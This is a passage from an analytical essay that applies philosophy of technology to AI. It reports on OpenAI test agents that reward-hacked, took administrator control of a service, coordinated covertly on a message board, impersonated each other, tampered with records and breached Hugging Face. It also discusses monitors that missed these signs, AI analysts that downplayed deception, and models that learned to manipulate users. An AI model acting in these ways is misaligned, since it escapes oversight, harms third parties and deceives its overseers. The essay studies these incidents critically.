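*Reward hacking*, the engineering term for earning a reward without doing a task as intended, explains better than mediation theory why the agents cheated at all. OpenAI found that cheating had increased, and had sometimes been rewarded, during the training that led to the main model involved. Mediation theory helps explain why the cheating took this form.

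Multistability also suggests that the same model will behave differently in different settings. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. OpenAI measured this itself, after the incident, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. But if the result holds up, it would be hard to predict a model's behaviour from a description of the model alone.

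### What the staff could see

Mediation theory is more useful for understanding the people who were responsible for the agents. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) applies it to cybersecurity, where staff learn about their networks from dashboards. Like the thermal camera, these dashboards show some things and hide others.

OpenAI dates the first improvised message board to May. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to agents that were using the shared service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it failed. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did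 not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were communicating.

Both alerts concerned the network or the software, and the repairs dealt with software and access. Tools that raise such alerts can detect an intrusion without showing that the intruders are cooperating. This may partly explain why OpenAI restarted the test so soon, but there must be other reasons, because the responders of 27 June had learned of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The staff on call may have considered cheating agents normal, or they may have lacked the authority to stop an important test. If nobody was in a position to understand what the agents could do together, the tracing condition for meaningful human control failed too.

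The failure of 4 July was the kind of breakdown that interests Possati. Only after the service stopped working did staff discover that agents had had administrator-level control for more than a week. The breakdown therefore gave OpenAI some protection, but it did not protect Hugging Face, because staff repaired what they thought had broken and the agents started a new message board a day after testing resumed. The attack itself fits Possati's theory less well. It was an anomaly in his sense, since the agents were working persistently, as OpenAI had trained them to, but nobody's identity was dissolving into a machine. "Anti-mediation" is therefore the wrong name for the danger.

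Wijk and colleagues also depended on what their tools showed them. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they had AI agents analyse them. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Verbeek's notation for composite intentionality fits the arrangement well:

investigators→(AI analysts→transcripts)

The second arrow affected what the investigators saw. One analyst failed to say plainly that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have exaggerated, since the other agents on the board had approved the action. The results also depended on how the investigators framed a question. In one classification, at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their records, while earlier,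 looser classifications gave about 50 per cent. Wijk and colleagues noticed and reported these problems without using Ihde's work, but a postphenomenologist would have known to look for them.

### What the agents did together

The theory is much harder to apply to what happened between the agents. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. While active, it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that began with it. Some agents recruited others, whose budgets were nearly used up, to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would inform the rest. The agents had rules for pausing shared work and vetoing plans, although one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. When a mix-up over names led one agent to impersonate another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

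A postphenomenologist could put an agent where Ihde puts the "I" and write agent→(board–other agents). This would describe a real influence of the board on how the agents communicated, much as an overfull inbox leads an office worker to create folders. When the board's main list grew too long, one agent created a mailbox for replies to its messages, and the practice spread.

But Ihde's "I" is someone who experiences the world, and neither report establishes that the agents experienced anything. Wijk and colleagues write about what the agents believed and hoped, which is shorthand for what the agents wrote and then did. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but the model had learned from human writing, which includes such exclamations.

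Postphenomenologists could insist that their theory requires an experiencing subject, but then they would have almost nothing to say about the 70,000 messages. Or they could drop that requirement and keep the idea that things direct whoever or whatever deals with them. The theory would then cover the agents, but it would no longer be a phenomenology. It would also have to compete with accounts of coordination from economics and computer science, which do not depend on an experiencing subject.

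They could avoid the choice by keeping the human and treating the agents as part of the background, like air conditioning. This accurately describes the position of OpenAI's staff, who did not connect their own agents with the attack until 20 July. But it reduces 1,200 agents with a division of labour to a single term in a formula.

Latour's delegation does better, because we can use it to trace a task from OpenAI to one agent and from that agent to another. Along the way, the task changed from breaking into a practice program to breaking into a company. Delegation helps to locate that change but does not explain why agents accepted work from strangers. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to settings without one. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply in one of the training runs behind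 the main model. A theory that begins with a technology in use will miss a cause that was in place before the test started.

### Two experiments

An experiment could show whether the theory can extend to relations among agents. Researchers could put 100 copies of a model in a sealed simulation, give them impossible but harmless tasks, and let them communicate through a single public list. A second group would have the same tasks and budgets but could communicate only through private mailboxes. The researchers would need many groups of each kind, because agents that read one another's messages do not decide independently, and one persuasive coordinator could sway all 100.

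Suppose that an average of 90 agents join a project to cheat the scorer when they share a public list, and 30 join when they have mailboxes. The model and tasks are the same, so the medium must have caused the difference. Mediation without a human would then be a real subject of study, and postphenomenologists might have something to contribute. If about 90 joined in both conditions, this feature of the medium would matter little. If other features also mattered little, training and the tasks would explain most of the behaviour, and replacing the "I" with an agent would have added only notation. Even the first result would support only a version of the theory that leaves out experience.

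Testing the claim about monitoring requires a different experiment, with human participants. Experienced on-call staff could review the records of a test like the one in June and decide whether to stop it. Half would see only the usual network alerts, and half would also see which agents had been messaging each other and what about. If the second group stopped the test much more often, OpenAI's tools probably helped to hide the danger. If both groups let it continue, the company should look instead at what it tells its staff to tolerate and who has the authority to stop a test.

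The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. An investigator with a broader scope could also ask what the staff on call had on their screens on 27 June.

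## Whether AI can be aligned with values that technology changes

Mediation theory is of limited use for agents that deal only with one another, but it is better suited to a problem raised by everyday use of AI. If using a system changes people's values, as ultrasound changed what many people expected of responsible parents, a developer cannot align the system with those values just once. A year later, the system may still suit its users, but only because they have come to want what it provides.

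### Technomoral change

*Technomoral change* is the term in the Dutch literature for change that technology causes in moral values or concepts. Tsjalling Swierstra, who did much to develop the idea, distinguishes "cold" morality, the routines people take for granted, from "hot" ethics, the debate that starts when something disrupts them. For example, fertility treatment allowed same-sex couples and older people to have children, and people then had to decide who had a right to the treatment.

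*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) tries to explain how technology changes values. Like Ihde, van de Poel and Kudina draw on John Dewey. They treat values as tools that people use to judge situations, carry over from earlier experience and partly share with the rest of their society. A tool that worked before may not work in a new situation.

On their account, a new technology can create what Dewey called an *indeterminate situation*, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. Their immediate reactions clash with their general values, so they look for a better way to understand the situation and try it out. Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate the possible results with Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother. She wants all four but also believes in justice, and she decides that three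 is fair because she is hungrier than he is. This new interpretation of a value for one case is *value dynamism*. If many people reach similar conclusions about other goods, their society may come to understand justice as distribution according to need, which is *value adaptation*. In a society with no idea of justice, repeated quarrels over food might produce one, which would be *value emergence*.

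Real cases are harder to classify. The internet made it easy to keep information indefinitely, and people began losing jobs over old photographs. In 2014 the European Court of Justice recognised what became known as the right to be forgotten, though a British law of 1974 had already allowed people not to disclose some old convictions. Van de Poel and Kudina treat the right as a case of adaptation, but they admit that one could argue for either of the other two categories. They give sustainability as an example of emergence, although German foresters already had a word for it in 1713. The categories are therefore more useful for asking how far a change has spread than for deciding whether a value is new.

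### Privacy and Google Glass

Google Glass, introduced in 2013, was a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek used it to study a change in values as it happened. They wanted to reduce the *Collingridge dilemma*, which is that people can easily alter a technology while it is new, but don't yet know its effects, and once they do, the technology is hard to alter. Technomoral change makes the dilemma worse because the values people use to judge the effects may also have changed by then.

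In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people expressed new meanings of privacy. They called this "morality in the making" and hoped it would help anticipate such changes, in a modest way, from what people were already saying. The timing was good because few people had the device.

Google had promised Glass wearers control over their own data, but this did little to reassure the people around them, who could not tell whether the camera was on. They worried about meeting a wearer on a date, in a cinema or in a gym changing room. According to van de Poel and Kudina, who summarise the research on Glass, people responded with several ideas of privacy besides control over data. These concerned the courtesy of not staring at strangers, the freedom to shape one's identity and the blurred line between remembering and forgetting.

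The study is good evidence that defining privacy as control over data left out much of what people cared about. It is weaker evidence that Glass changed the value, because people who comment online are not a representative group, some of them may never have met a wearer, and nobody had recorded what they thought about privacy beforehand. The commenters may also have been returning to an older idea. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Change and Technological Design* that people once understood privacy more in terms of space, as a room of one's own. Whether Glass changed the value hardly mattered for Google, which had designed for too narrow an idea of privacy either way.

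### Designing for values that may change

Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that researchers in value-sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change after people adopt a system. Van der Weij and colleagues at Delft, including Van de Poel, distinguish five kinds of change. A new value may emerge, or an existing one may become relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines once neighbours complained about the noise. Priorities can shift, as when car designers began to give more weight to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians. The meaning of a value can change, or the meaning can stay the same while designers derive different requirements from it. Change can therefore occur at any level of the values hierarchy.

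The team recommend that designers try to anticipate such changes, for instance by writing scenarios. The designers would first describe present morality, then imagine the controversies a technology might cause and how people might settle them. Like Umbrello and van de Poel, the team also recommend small trials and continued monitoring. Software called ValueMonitor can help by tracing values in texts, even where the words for those values do not appear.

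Their last proposals concern the design itself. An *adaptable* product can change, like an app with settings that users adjust to suit their values. A product that is *flexible in use* stays the same but allows different uses, like a thermostat that people can also set by hand. A *value-robust* design still works acceptably if people come to rank or interpret their values differently.

The account of value robustness is ambiguous about how to choose a design. The team want one that is "good enough" under several sets of values, but they also tell designers to choose the one with the best average. Suppose one design scores 9, 9 and 0 out of 10 under three sets of values, and another scores 5 under all three. The first has the better average (6 against 5), but it is useless if people come to hold the third set. "Good enough" is the safer rule for a technology that would be hard to withdraw.

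A more serious limitation is that the team recommend these design strategies mainly for changes that come from outside the technology. That suits a thermostat, which does not persuade its owner to prefer a different temperature. A chatbot may well change what its users want, and if it is also adaptable, it will adjust to the changes it has caused. Monitoring could reveal that users' values had changed, but not, by itself, why. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, Van de Poel called it worrying that companies competing over generative AI left hardly any time to think about values, let alone changing ones.

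### A system that gains by changing its user

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, computer scientists at Berkeley, studied this kind of influence in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In reinforcement learning, engineers usually describe a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, and a fixed rule that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring rule vary with the person judging.

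They write θ for a person's *cognitive state*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives when action a changes situation s into situation s′. A transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the action produces both the new situation s′ and a new cognitive state θ′, so the same action can change both the world and the person who scores it. They call this model a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. In their sense, a system influences people if people's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

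An invented example shows why this matters. A news assistant serves a woman called Mira for two days, and each day it shows her either careful reporting or angry commentary. At first she prefers careful reporting, and seeing it doesn't change her preferences. One day of angry commentary changes them permanently. The table shows how satisfied she is, in points.

| | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
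|---|---|---|
| **Careful reporting** | 6 | 2 |
| **Angry commentary** | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the developer scores each day by the preferences Mira has on that day. Two days of careful reporting earn 6 + 6 = 12 points. Two days of angry commentary earn 4 + 10 = 14, because her preferences have changed by the second day. If the developer trains the assistant to earn as many points as possible, it will learn to change her preferences, although nobody intended that and she would have objected at the start.

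The developer could use other preferences for the scoring:

| Preferences used to score both days | Careful reporting on both days | Angry commentary on both days |
|---|---|---|
| **Those she has on each day** | 12 | 14 |
| **Her original ones** | 12 | 8 |
| **Her final ones** | 12 | 20 |

Showing one day of each does not rank first under any of these rules. The assistant's best plan therefore depends on whether Mira's earlier or later values should count, and we cannot tell that from the figures.

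Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over time come closest to scoring each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots resembles scoring by final preferences, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. That would help explain why chatbots flatter people. These comparisons are simplified, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, but they draw attention to a choice that developers could easily overlook.

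Scoring by original preferences protects Mira in this example, but it can fail in other cases. If she had already preferred angry commentary when the assistant learned what she liked, it would try to preserve that preference, and to restore it if she changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become one, even though he will hate the life once he has it.

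Making the assistant consider only one day at a time would also protect Mira, because 6 is more than 4. But a system that considers only the next click may choose misleading headlines, which gradually destroy users' trust. A system that plans further ahead would detect that loss, so no planning period is safe in every case.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, two of which they devised. One of these two allows the system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. If Mira would read careful reporting without the assistant, this rule forbids the angry commentary, because it scores 8 by her original preferences and the reporting scores 12.

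Despite its appeal, the rule also forbids some changes that most people would want. The same numbers could describe a beginner at the piano, with easy tunes in place of careful reporting and difficult exercises in place of angry commentary. She prefers the tunes at first, but after some practice she finds them dull and loves the exercises. The rule forbids a piano teacher from bringing about this change, for the same reason as before. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right choice. All eight rules either permit influence that seems wrong or are so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings.

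### Work since the model

Later in 2024 Marcus Williams, Carroll and others tested part of this experimentally. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify them and behave well towards the rest. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how far a chatbot can change a real person's preferences.

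In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company later said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The case fits the concern about rewarding AI for whatever pleases people, although users can rate flattery highly without their values changing.

Tianyi Qiu and others have studied something closer to technomoral change. They trained language models on texts from the thirteenth century onwards and used them to test whether alignment methods can follow, or even predict, changes in moral views. The test can measure how well a method tracks a trend, but someone still has to judge whether the trend is progress.

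On the Dutch side, *Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes monitoring changes in values throughout a technology's life, including maintenance. It draws on process philosophy, which treats change as more basic than fixed things, so every part of a system can be described as changing.

### What each literature could take from the other

The two groups show little sign of having read each other. Van de Poel and Kudina cite no alignment research. The 2024 model came after their paper, but Stuart Russell, one of its authors, had already warned in a 2019 book that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In their main text, Carroll and colleagues refer to Parfit and other philosophers who have written about changing preferences, but not to the work on value change from Delft and Twente. The one link is in their bibliography,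 which includes a long report on AI assistants whose many authors include Michael Klenk, a Delft philosopher who studies manipulation.

The Dutch philosophers would gain a way to ask whether a system benefits from a change in values. Their closest thing to a test for a bad change is whether the new value resolves the situation that made people uneasy. Mira's change would pass, because she is no longer uneasy and enjoys the commentary. Van de Poel and Kudina add that success depends on the world as well as on people's feelings, so an idea of sustainability that did nothing for the environment would fail, however pleased people were with it. This helps when a bad value causes visible damage, but a change in what Mira enjoys may cause none. *Understanding value change* treats judging such changes as a further question, separate from describing them.

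Carroll and colleagues' approach would involve checking how a change in someone's values affects the system's reward. Objections to Glass made it harder to sell, so there is no reason to suspect that it had manipulated people into objecting. Mira's change raised her assistant's score, which is a reason to investigate. A higher score is only a warning sign of manipulation, since a piano app would also score better once its user had learned to love the exercises.

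Alignment researchers could learn from the Dutch work that their list of possible values may be incomplete. Carroll and colleagues assume that the analyst knows every cognitive state a person could reach and how a person in each state would score the system's actions. An engineer listing the values relevant to power stations in 1950 would probably have left out sustainability. Carroll and colleagues say that in practice a system would have to learn these states and scores, but it cannot learn from ratings how people will judge its actions once they hold a value that nobody holds yet. Studies like the one on Glass could give an early indication of such values, because people often describe what bothers them before they have a name for it.

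The Dutch work also makes it harder to say what would have happened without the system. When an app is new, a developer can estimate this for one user by looking at people who do not have it. Once most people use AI assistants, people without one will still live among friends, colleagues and politicians who use them, and their values may shift too. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, and suggest extending their model from individuals to the changing preferences of whole societies. The philosophers' case studies would help with that extension, since technomoral change is largely about societies.

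An experiment could combine the two approaches. A developer could switch off the news assistant for a month for randomly chosen volunteers, show them how their reading had changed, and ask whether they wanted the assistant back. If many of them regretted the change, the developer would have strong evidence against it, because they would be rejecting it even by their later preferences. If they were happy with the change, that would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the assistant might have produced that attitude as well. The developer would then still have to decide how much weight to give to what the volunteers had wanted at the start.
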